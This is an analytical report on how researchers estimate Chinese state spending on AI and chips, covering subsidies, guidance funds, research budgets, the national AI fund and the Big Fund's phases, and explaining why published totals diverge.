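# Estimates of Chinese State Investment in AI and Semiconductors

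## What counts as state investment, and why do the totals differ so much?

China's central and local governments support artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductor companies through research budgets, grants, tax breaks, share purchases, cheap bank loans and government orders. They publish no total for either industry, so researchers build their own estimates from company accounts, fund registrations and scattered budget lines. The results differ by a factor of ten or more, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. Writers use "state investment" for both the amount a city hopes to raise for a chip fund, which it may never raise, and a grant that a chip maker has already received and does not have to repay.

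### The channels of support

Research money is the most visible channel. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, traces public funding for AI research and development (R&D) through the National Key R&D Programs, an AI "megaproject" that began in 2018, and the State Key Labs, nearly 40 percent of which are based at companies such as iFlytek and Huawei. Ministries also award grants. In 2021 the finance and industry ministries promised about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) over five years to the first batches of "Little Giants", smaller firms that the government considers important to its supply chains.

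Tax breaks reach far more companies. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains that officially recognised high-tech firms pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25, and that chip and software firms get tax holidays of several years. Since 2023, any qualifying company has also been able to deduct 200 percent of its research spending from taxable profit. At the standard rate, 100 yuan of research spending then cuts the tax bill by 50 yuan, compared with 25 yuan under an ordinary deduction. Grants and tax breaks are subsidies in the strict sense because firms do not have to repay them.

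A loan from a state bank is harder to classify. The firm must repay it, so economists usually count only the interest the firm saves compared with what a similar borrower would pay at market rates. The OECD found that this discount averaged 3.2 percentage points in 2023 across the firms it covers. At that discount, a company with a 10 billion yuan loan saves 320 million yuan a year. Counting the whole loan as state support therefore gives a figure about thirty times larger than counting the saving.

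Procurement raises a similar problem because the government gets goods for its money, and the support lies in the higher price or the guaranteed customer. The total also depends on whether state-owned enterprises count as part of the government. Government bodies bought about 3.5 trillion yuan of goods and services in 2022, while state-owned enterprises bought about 38 trillion.

Choices like these separate two estimates of spending across all Chinese industries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put industrial policy spending at more than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, and the International Monetary Fund put it at roughly 4 percent in 2023. DiPippo and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the Fund's economists putting a market value on cheap credit and land and assuming that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones. DiPippo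 co-wrote the lower estimate and so has an interest in this argument, but some evidence supports it. Listed firms took 30 to 50 percent of all subsidies to industrial firms between 2007 and 2013, so they may not be typical of unlisted ones. Neither estimate puts a value on procurement preferences.

### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds produce the largest and least reliable numbers of any state investment channel. These are government-seeded investment funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) reconstructs the usual process from Chinese audits, regulations and press interviews. A ministry, province or city creates the fund and announces how much it should raise. It supplies 20 to 30 percent of that target from its own budget and seeks the rest from outside investors, whose money Chinese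 officials call "social capital". These investors become limited partners, who share the gains or losses, while a general partner runs the fund and picks the investments.

Much "social capital" comes from state-owned companies and state banks rather than private investors. Wei, Ang and Jia report in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that private capital made up only 15 percent of the money raised by 235 funds that national auditors examined in 2016. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital committed to private equity as a whole in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021.

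Some guidance funds buy shares in companies directly. Others act as "mother funds" and buy into sub-funds, which then choose the companies. Li and Ban (2025), in *Financing Technological Innovation in China*, reconstruct one chain of funds from corporate registers. The National Manufacturing Industry Transformation and Upgrading Fund, which began in 2019, is at the top. The Ministry of Finance owns 15.29 percent of it, and the other owners include an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank, insurers, the state tobacco company and several provincial and city bodies. It has no private shareholders. This fund holds 29.93 percent of a sub-fund in Sichuan province, just under the regulatory limit of 30 percent. The Sichuan fund has bought stakes in a medical technology company, a smart-meter company and a firm in semiconductors and displays.

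The government's share of the Sichuan fund depends on which investors are counted as government. Multiplying the two shares shows that the Ministry of Finance accounts for less than 5 percent of the fund through this chain. The whole mother fund, whose owners are all state-linked, accounts for 30 percent, and any other state investors in the Sichuan fund would raise the share further.

A sub-fund must typically invest in its own region one to two times the amount the mother fund committed to it. The fund takes its profit or loss when a company it has invested in lists on a stock exchange or another investor buys the stake.

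The subsidy in a share purchase is the return that the state gives up by accepting worse terms than a private investor would, which is hard to observe. Counting the whole purchase price as a subsidy would be wrong for the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, the central state-led fund for chips. Wei and colleagues note that it put 31.3 billion yuan of its first phase into 19 listed companies and recorded a return of 125 percent between 2014 and 2019. Many share purchases also work partly as loans. Wang finds in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals oblige the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a listing date.

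### From target to investment

A fund's size can mean several things, and the amount usually shrinks from one to the next:

- The funding target is the sum the fund says it hopes to raise.
- Committed capital is what investors have pledged, whether or not they have paid. Analysts often take it from the fund's registered capital.
- Paid-in capital is the part of the pledges that has reached the fund.
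- Invested capital is what the fund has placed in companies.

An estimate of state support for AI or chips must also exclude non-government money and money that goes to other industries. Wang estimates that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital from 2000 to 2023 was AI-related.

Fund targets are high for political reasons. Local leaders change posts every few years, and announcing a big fund shows enthusiasm for the central government's priorities. Their successors often ignore the old fund and start their own. One private-equity executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in rich coastal provinces can ensure that up to 70 percent of a target is raised, while some northern ones contribute at most 10 percent and leave the fund's managers to find the rest. Governments can also withdraw commitments. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had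 pledged to them.

Layers of funds can also lead to double counting. Suppose a mother fund of 10 billion yuan puts 3 billion into a sub-fund that raises another 7 billion elsewhere. The two funds have 20 billion yuan of capital on paper but only 17 billion yuan of outside money. Wang gives the size of the 2025 national venture capital guidance fund as 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). It seeds three regional funds with registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, so adding these to the national fund would count the national money in them twice. The government also hopes the fund will draw a trillion yuan of regional and private capital into its chosen sectors over its lifetime, so estimates can count the same programme as either 100 billion or 1 trillion yuan.

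Government guidance funds are sometimes designed to multiply budget money. Analysts at a Chinese brokerage, 魏, 陈 and colleagues (2024), estimate in *政府引导基金的抉与择* that a mother fund and its sub-funds together turn one yuan of budget money into about four. A total for the whole structure may therefore be a fair measure of the money mobilised but overstate the budget's contribution about fourfold.

The totals also cover different periods. Fund totals have accumulated since the early 2000s, whereas a research budget covers a single year. Wei and colleagues compare a cumulative funding target of 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion) with one year of US federal research spending, $157.8 billion, although the first is money the funds hoped to raise over many years and the second is money actually spent. Annual commitments are much smaller. *领投未来 湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), by the data firm 执中 (Zerone),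 shows that institutional investors of every kind committed about 1.28 trillion yuan to Chinese private-equity funds in 2024, down from 2 trillion in 2021.

### All guidance funds together

Most studies use a database kept by the market research firm Zero2IPO. Wang reports that it counted 2,178 guidance funds at the end of 2024, with 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) of committed capital, measured by registered capital. These figures include partnerships with private firms to build infrastructure. Without them, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan ($895 billion), or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan ($1.44 trillion) target. The 155 infrastructure partnerships therefore account for 1.26 trillion yuan of the larger total.

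A much higher figure comes from DiPippo and colleagues, who write that commitments to guidance funds had passed 13 trillion yuan by 2025 and that the funds had invested roughly half of it. They cite Li and Ban, whose main text gives 13 trillion yuan ($1.8 trillion) as the target of 2,126 funds in August 2024, based on a rival database called CVSource, although a footnote describes the same sum as "accumulated capital". The claim about half comes from a different study, which reports "confirmed contributions" of 6.61 trillion yuan in 2022 against a target of 12.84 trillion. These contributions are close in size to Zero2IPO's committed capital and are probably the same quantity. DiPippo and colleagues therefore report a target as a commitment, and money that investors had pledged or paid to funds as money that the funds had invested.

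杨 (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, a China Securities Journal article, quotes a political adviser who put the money under management in government investment funds at about 4.5 trillion yuan in June 2024. The article also gives Zero2IPO's target figure for the end of 2023, which is 12.19 trillion yuan. It does not define "under management", but the smaller figure may be closer to what the funds actually hold.

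| Date | Funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Other measure (trillion yuan) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised | Luong and colleagues |
| 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 | | Wei and colleagues |
| 2022 | | 12.84 | 6.61 "confirmed contributions" | Li and Ban |
| End of 2023 | | 12.19 | | 杨 |
| June 2024 | over 2,000 | | 4.5 under management | 杨 |
| August 2024 | 2,126 | 13 | | Li and Ban |
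| End of 2024 | 2,178 | | 7.7 committed | Wang |
| End of 2024, without infrastructure partnerships | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 committed | Wang |

The targets do not form a consistent series, probably because the databases include different funds. But pledges fall well short of targets wherever both are known.

The amount that has reached companies is even less certain, and the best evidence is a count of funds rather than yuan. Wei and colleagues found that 480 of 1,849 funds, or 26 percent, had met their target size by 2021. Only 633, about a third, had made any investment. The study counted buying a share in a sub-fund as an investment, so some of that money may still have been in the sub-funds. These proportions can't be applied to the money, because national funds are several times larger than local ones. A few large, active funds could hold much of the capital while hundreds of small funds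 have invested nothing.

The central government has responded with tighter rules. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first national guidelines for these funds. They separate industrial funds from venture funds, forbid using the funds for hidden borrowing, and protect managers from blame for ordinary losses if they followed the rules. Further regulations came in December 2025 and June 2026, according to 张 and 张 in *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*. The December measures, which the ministries published in January 2026, add lists of encouraged and prohibited investments, compulsory registration and yearly evaluations. Registration could give the ministries a better count than any private database, though they might not share it.

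### Support outside the budget

The channels that are easier to measure have been shrinking. DiPippo and colleagues found that subsidies disclosed by 5,377 listed non-financial companies rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. Their estimate of corporate tax breaks for the same companies peaked at 367 billion yuan in 2022 and fell to 308 billion in 2025. Government procurement began falling earlier, from 4.1 percent of GDP in 2016 to 2.5 percent in 2024. The main cause is that the property slump cut local governments' income from land sales, leaving them less to spend.

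The totals differ partly because state support changes form. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, by Cheng, Xu and Yang, compares cities that had relied more and less heavily on subsidies before a reform of the national Budget Law, and finds that tighter budgets pushed local governments to replace subsidies with government venture capital. An analyst who tracked only grants would see support falling in a city that had begun to buy shares instead. Company accounts also miss subsidies that go to customers. In 2025 the central government spent about 300 billion yuan helping people trade in old cars, appliances and electronics for new ones, and the manufacturers did not have to report any of it as a subsidy.

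The cost of mandates is even harder to estimate. The central government requires public agencies to buy domestic operating systems, databases and servers that meet its security standards, and it presses state-owned enterprises to try out newly developed Chinese equipment. Rules that the State Council issued in September 2025 give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts, so a Chinese supplier can win with a higher bid. Regulators have also set quotas for banks to expand their lending to manufacturers at double-digit rates. DiPippo and colleagues describe such orders as a way to spread the cost of industrial policy across the firms and institutions that must comply. If the new equipment fails or the borrower defaults, much of the loss falls on a state enterprise or a bank and does not appear in the government's budget for that year.

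## How much does the Chinese state spend on AI?

The best-known figure for Chinese AI spending comes from a July 2018 speech at an Air Force Association event by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general. She said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was public or for research, and she did not publish her method. Commentators treated the figure as a government research budget anyway. A 2019 article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI R&D in fiscal year 2020.

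The Chinese government reported spending 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) on all civilian R&D in 2018. A public AI research budget of $70 billion would have exceeded that total, and even $20 billion would have been almost a third of it.

### CSET's estimate for 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development. China's Ministry of Finance publishes government spending on basic research, applied research and experimental development, but does not separate out AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore estimated the share of each budget that went to AI. They also had to estimate the military research budget itself.

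| R&D in 2018 | Total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI R&D (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence R&D (presumed) | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of basic research spending from the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 percent of the grant money. This is similar to the foundation's own statistics, which show that 1.2 percent of spending in its main programme went to AI, or 3.2 percent if automation counts as AI.

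For applied work, Acharya and Arnold examined 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, issued from October 2018 to August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods. The number rose to 85 when they also accepted words such as "smart", "robot" and "autonomous". The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that all those within a programme received the same amount. This put AI's share of the money at 3 percent on the strict count and 13 percent on the broader one. They lowered the 13 percent to 10 percent because many of the extra projects involved robots, factories or infrastructure, where much of the money probably went on hardware.

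The defence figure is the weakest. The ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan larger than the sum of its line items, and earlier research on the Chinese budget had attributed such gaps to the military. Acharya and Arnold assumed that the whole gap was military spending, counted about 60 percent of it, or 185 billion yuan, as R&D, and applied roughly the civilian AI shares to that amount. They thought it highly unlikely that all the money was military, but the low end of their range also uses the full 185 billion yuan, so 13.5 billion is not a true minimum.

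The high and low totals differ by 44 billion yuan. About 26 billion of the difference comes from the AI share of applied research and development, and another 17 billion from defence. The applied share matters so much because Acharya and Arnold took it from National Key R&D Programs funding calls worth 13.6 billion yuan and used it for a budget 27 times as large. If those programs devote a larger share of their funding to AI than the rest of Chinese applied research does, the estimate is too high.

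They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI R&D in 2018, or closer to $10 billion at most. They were more confident that it did not spend tens of billions. They also asked readers to treat the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### A much narrower count

A second American team found only 912 million yuan ($138 million) for the same year. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They wanted to know which Chinese spending one could fairly compare with the US federal figure. To qualify, money had to come from the central government, go mainly to AI and to R&D, and be likely to materialise. They left out military research and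 counted three programmes:

- 210 million yuan ($32 million) in grants from the Natural Science Foundation
- 162 million yuan ($24 million) from the National Key R&D Programs
- 540 million yuan ($82 million) from the AI megaproject

They called the result a lower bound. They took their definition of AI from a US budget category, which excludes projects that belong mainly under another heading, such as robotics or large-scale data management. A keyword search of the National Key R&D Programs found 61 projects, but only 11 met the definition, and these received 0.7 percent of the programmes' money. CSET's figure for the same programmes was 3 to 13 percent. Even in the US, the category covered only about two-thirds of the civilian AI research in the 2020 federal budget.

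The $138 million is not really an annual figure either, because more than half of it is for the megaproject, whose budget Colvin and colleagues assumed would cover several years. They guessed the AI share of that budget by assuming that its 16 research tasks would get equal amounts and counting the 10 that fitted their definition.

Definitions explain only a small part of the gap between the two estimates. Colvin and colleagues calculate that CSET's approach gives $211 million to $452 million for the same three programmes, at most about three times their own figure. The rest of the gap comes from extrapolation. The Natural Science Foundation and the National Key R&D Programs account for only about a tenth of the government's civilian R&D spending, and CSET assumed that the other nine-tenths was similar. Colvin and colleagues declined to extrapolate, partly because both teams had chosen programmes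 they already knew funded AI.

The objection is fair and suggests that CSET's range is too high. Applying Colvin and colleagues' shares to CSET's budgets would give a civilian total of about 3 billion yuan, compared with CSET's 11.7 to 39 billion. But the $138 million is not an estimate of the total, because universities and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences receive regular funding outside these competitions, and some of it must pay for AI research.

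Both counts describe 2018, before the boom in large language models. The Natural Science Foundation's budget was 30.7 billion yuan that year and, according to Luong, 42.8 billion ($6 billion) in 2023. AI's share of its grants was also growing quickly. Acharya and Arnold found that its AI-related funding roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. Public AI research spending is therefore probably well above its 2018 level, but these figures cover too little of the budget to show by how much. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) still cites the upper end of CSET's estimate for China's public AI research and adds only that spending has grown rapidly since.

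### Buying AI products

Research budgets don't include what the government pays for finished AI products. Beraja and colleagues estimate government procurement of AI at $5.6 billion a year, roughly equal to the top of CSET's range for civilian research.

Military purchases are harder to see. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), another CSET study, by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examines the Chinese military's AI contracts. Luong cites one of these, a 2020 contract for the company 4Paradigm to supply the army with software for decision-making and for teams of people and machines. Such contracts are more direct evidence than a gap in the finance ministry's accounts, but they can't confirm or refute CSET's defence figure, because that figure covers research and a contract may be for a finished product. Adding the value of contracts to that figure would count some money twice wherever a contract also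 pays for development.

### Investment in AI companies

Acharya and Arnold kept guidance funds out of their research estimate because a company can spend an investor's money on any part of its business. In an appendix they worked out separately how much these funds might have put into AI in 2018. At their exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the steps were:

1. They picked out 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other new technologies. Together these had targets of about 4.3 trillion yuan ($628 billion).
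2. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 had probably raised at most 1.4 trillion yuan ($209 billion).
3. The Big Fund had been investing about 20 percent of its capital a year. At that speed the 48 funds would have invested about 280 billion yuan ($40 billion) in 2018.
4. If 5 to 20 percent of this went to AI, the total was roughly 14 to 55 billion yuan ($2 to 8 billion).

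The top of the final range is about an eightieth of the targets. Acharya and Arnold still thought it was too high, because most funds invest more slowly than the Big Fund and because they had assumed that guidance funds were about twice as focused on AI as the research programmes. Some of the 48 funds had also barely started. Shanghai announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund in September 2018, but it began operating in August 2019 with only 10 billion yuan. The estimate also includes capital from outside investors, so the government's contribution was smaller.

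Colvin and colleagues reached a similar upper limit by a different method. They reasoned that guidance funds could not have invested more in Chinese AI start-ups in 2018 than the total venture investment, state and private, which data firms put at about $6 billion.

Beraja and colleagues traced the money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds, linking over 90 percent of it to ordinary companies. By their count, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which was 23 percent of their total investment. This is very probably the source of Wang's figure of nearly a quarter. The investment in AI grew steadily from 2015. If all of it had come in the nine years from 2015 to 2023, the average would be about $20 billion a year, well over double CSET's upper limit for 2018.

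Part of the difference arises because Beraja and colleagues covered every government fund they could find. They also defined AI firms very broadly. They searched the business descriptions in China's company register for keywords including "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", and found about 1.4 million AI firms. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the number of AI companies in China at just over 6,600 in June 2026, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). That is fewer than the number of firms with government investment under the broad definition.

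Under the keyword method, a maker of packaging machines whose registration mentions automation counts as an AI firm, and all state investment in it counts as AI investment. The 23 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit. Beraja and colleagues applied the same definition to private venture funds and got 21 percent. On this evidence, government funds favoured AI hardly more than private investors did.

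The $912 billion total is also ambiguous, because Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as the amount government funds invested and in another as the funds' total capital.

### The national AI fund

Funds that invest only in AI avoid most of the problem of definition. The industry and finance ministries set up the largest one, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, in January 2025 with committed capital of 60.06 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Almost none of this was new money. It came from the third phase of the Big Fund and a state-owned asset manager, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) puts the Big Fund's share at 60 billion yuan. The Big Fund's third phase has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, so adding the two funds together to get 404 billion counts 60 billion twice. A total for chips that includes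 all 344 billion also includes this money for AI.

The AI fund has a life of 13 years, over which its capital averages about 4.6 billion yuan a year. How much it has invested is unclear. In October 2026 Wei Wei, the official who gave the count of AI companies, announced that the fund had backed a number of good projects, but he did not name them. Caixin lists three direct investments that have become public:

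- about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek, the developer of the AI models of that name
- 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling AI, the video-generation business of the internet company Kuaishou
- an unspecified amount in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models

战投观察, an online investment commentary account, found about 16 deals in company registers and news reports. It puts the disclosed sums at about 5.4 billion yuan after 21 months, or 9 percent of the fund's capital. The source is weak, and the real amount could be higher because some deals have no public price. Still, both counts suggest that the fund had invested far less than its 60 billion yuan of capital.

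The three investments on Caixin's list also differ from what the fund's managers had led people to expect. The fund was supposed to support young companies, as the headline of South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) suggests, but it bought into DeepSeek at a valuation of 350 billion yuan and into Moonshot at a valuation of $35 billion.

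Other state investors put money into the same companies, so the AI fund's stakes understate the state's role. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. If this was the round the AI fund joined, the fund supplied about 1 percent of the money.

战投观察 also looked at two older state funds that invest heavily in AI. The internet regulator and the finance ministry planned 100 billion yuan for the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017, but investors have paid in only 30.1 billion. At least 36 of its 100 companies work in AI. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, has a 26 billion yuan fund with 58 investments. The account classes about 43 of these as AI, but that includes quantum technology companies, and the fund has backed nine of those.

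The 100 billion yuan national venture capital guidance fund is harder to count as AI spending. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* covered it as an AI fund, but it also invests in chips, quantum technology and biomedicine. Wang reports that its three regional funds have signed more than 25 deals across these fields. The government hopes the fund will mobilise a trillion yuan over the next 20 years, an average of 50 billion yuan a year across all sectors. The fund's own 100 billion yuan averages 5 billion a year over the same period.

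### Computing capacity

China also sets national targets for computing power, measured in EFLOPS (10^18 calculations a second). Multiplying such a target by the price of AI chips would not give an estimate of state spending.

One reason is that the target can be met with public or private money. If Alibaba buys chips for its own data centre, China's computing capacity grows without any public spending. If a city supports the same data centre with cheap land or electricity, the public pays part of the cost, but the capacity figure is the same.

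A data centre's rating in EFLOPS can also vary greatly with the length of the numbers used in the calculations. AI models can often use numbers only 8 or 16 bits long, and an AI chip can do many more calculations a second with these than with the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulations. Two centres with the same rating may also have cost very different amounts if one contains a few thousand advanced processors and the other many more old ones.

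Official plans contain other large numbers that are easy to mistake for public spending. The electronics industry plan for 2026 to 2030 promises support for AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The plan also calls for the industry's larger companies to have revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030 and for R&D to reach 3.5 percent. If that is a share of revenue, R&D spending would exceed 1 trillion yuan a year, but most of it would come from the companies. Treating that sum as a government budget would repeat the mistake commentators made with Jamieson's $70 billion.

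Rated capacity can also overstate how much computing a data centre does. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle since the boom of 2023 or have run at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. At 25 percent, a centre rated at 4 EFLOPS provides only 1.

Some of this waste comes from how local governments respond to national priorities. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, the central government wanted to move heavy computing work to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. In 2023 and 2024, developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects, many of them outside the west. They have since scrapped more than 100, and the central planning agency has made approval harder to get. An estimate that added up the budgets of the proposed projects would include money that nobody spent.

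## How much state money has gone into Chinese chips?

The Big Fund is the easiest part of China's chip support to track, because its capital appears in the company register and many of the companies it backs are publicly listed. The finance ministry is its largest investor, and state banks, state-owned companies and local governments supply most of the rest. The fund takes minority stakes. Sayari, a corporate data firm, counts more than 70 direct holdings, many of them investment funds.

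The fund has had three phases, each a separate legal entity with its own capital. The main accounts of what they bought are *China's SME Industrial Policy in 5 Charts* (Ebrahimi, 2025), a study of semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), and *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (TrendForce, 2026), which draws on the Chinese trade press. The dollar figures for capital are from *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024).

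| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 2014 | 2019 | May 2024 |
| Capital | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) |
| Finance ministry's share | 36.47% | 11.02% | 17.44% |
| Other investors | 15 others | State bodies, state-owned companies and some private firms | 18 state-owned investors, including China Development Bank Capital (10.47%), Shanghai Guosheng (8.72%) and the six largest state banks |
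| Main purchases | Chip manufacturing 67%, design 17%, packaging and testing 10%, equipment and materials 6% | Mostly chip factories, including those of SMIC, and memory makers | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips, then a large factory in 2026 |
| Stage in late 2026 | Selling stakes after 12 years | Investing and selling after 7 years | Investing, 2.5 years into a planned 15 |

### From 344 billion yuan to a yearly sum

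Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan is registered capital, according to a Taipei Times (2024) report based on the company register, and the 19 investors can take years to pay it. China Construction Bank has up to ten years from the fund's registration to pay the 21.5 billion yuan it pledged, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024).

The fund's managers then need time to find companies to invest in. According to TrendForce, phase III is planned to last 15 years, so its 344 billion yuan would average 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) a year, though the managers will probably not spread it evenly. If they invested 20 percent a year, the rate Acharya and Arnold observed in phase I, they would invest 69 billion yuan ($9.5 billion) a year and run out of money in five years. Phase II was a little slower. Ebrahimi reports that by March 2022,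 about two and a half years after it began, it had announced investments of 79 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 38 companies, or roughly 16 percent of its capital a year.

Excluding the 60 billion yuan in the national AI fund, phase III provides an average of 19 billion yuan a year for chips if spread over 15 years, or 57 billion a year over five.

### What phase III has bought

*China's Big Fund Phase 3* (Li, January 2025) reported that phase III had launched with an investment of 160 billion yuan ($21.9 billion). This money almost certainly went to the phase's own investment vehicles, not to companies. Eight months later, Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025) described a deal with a subsidiary of the equipment maker Piotech as the first since the fund's launch. Phase III had therefore allocated about 220 billion yuan, including the money for the AI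 fund, before any chip company is known to have received any of it. That is nearly two-thirds of the phase's capital.

Three of its chip deals have a known or calculable price:

- 450 million yuan in the Piotech subsidiary, Tuojing Jianke, which makes machines for stacking and bonding chips
- 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of Tiansui Xinyuan, which owns image-processing designs for cars
- 15 percent of a company that is building a factory in Wuxi for Hua Hong, one of China's largest contract chip makers

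*华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that the Hua Hong factory company's registered capital rose to $4.17 billion in October 2026. The price of the fund's 15 percent stake is therefore about $630 million, or 4.2 billion yuan at the mid-2026 exchange rate. This too is a commitment, and the fund may pay it in stages.

The three deals total about 5 billion yuan, or 1.5 percent of phase III's capital. Adding the national AI fund's 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed investments would bring the total to 3 percent. The true amount is higher, because TrendForce lists several other stakes without a price, including ones in the AI chip designer TsingMicro and the packaging company Anhui Juhe. But at the first phase's pace, phase III would have invested about 170 billion yuan by now. The unpriced deals are mostly in young or specialised companies and are unlikely to account for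 much of the difference.

Investment may be speeding up. In August 2026 TrendForce described a fund that had shifted from factories for older types of chip to equipment, packaging and AI chips. The Hua Hong deal followed two months later, and is more than five times as large as the other two deals with known prices combined. In November DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* page carried a report that phase III was moving into large-scale manufacturing and purchases of equipment companies. Investments in a few more factories could quickly raise the total.

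A rough estimate from these numbers is that the fund's three phases have put 220 to 350 billion yuan ($31 to 49 billion) into chips since 2014, out of 687 billion yuan in combined capital. This assumes that phase I invested all its capital and that phase II invested between the 79 billion yuan announced by early 2022 and its full 204 billion.

### Returns, sales and arrests

The Big Fund has made money on at least some of its investments. Wei and colleagues reported a 125 percent return for 2014 to 2019, which would have turned 31.3 billion yuan into about 70 billion. However, that return covers only 19 listed companies, which had received less than a quarter of phase I's capital. Companies that list tend to be more successful, so the return on the rest was probably lower. Some of the largest holdings, such as the memory maker YMTC, had no market price at the time.

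The fund's older phases are now selling some of their holdings. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) reported a series of sales in early 2026, including part of the fund's stake in Anlogic, a chip designer. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* lists five companies and the size of each reduction, most of them small. The fund owned 15.49 percent of the wafer maker Shanghai Siltronic and planned to sell up to 3 percent of the company. It cut its stake in the network chip designer Centec from 14.6 to 14 percent.

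Investment funds normally sell their holdings as they age, and phase III was buying at the same time, so the sales are weaker evidence that a decade of subsidies is ending than China Policy suggests. They do mean that a total of everything the fund has ever invested overstates what the state still has at stake. If the state reinvests the proceeds, such a total can also count the same yuan twice.

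In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that manages its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024, according to Lim. China Policy writes that Ding Wenwu, the former general manager, and Lu Jun, the former president, are both still awaiting trial. Caixin linked the cases to a "reset" of the fund, and investors who spoke to it in 2026 expected phase III to be more cautious as a result. That caution may be one reason for phase III's slow start.

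### A larger stake in SMIC

In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, without putting more money into the company. It exchanged its shares in SMNC, SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, for shares in SMIC. Cao (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), to the Big Fund and four other SMNC shareholders in return for their combined 49 percent of SMNC.

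The state's money had reached SMNC years earlier. An analyst who compared the value of the fund's SMIC shares before and after the deal would record billions of yuan of new support, and would count the same money twice if the total already included the original investment in SMNC. The deal brought SMIC no cash and so financed no expansion, although Cao writes that it underscores Beijing's reliance on the fund to finance the chip industry's expansion. By contrast, Phase II's largest investment put $1.5 billion (about 10.7 billion yuan) of new capital into SMIC, according to TrendForce.

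### Local money

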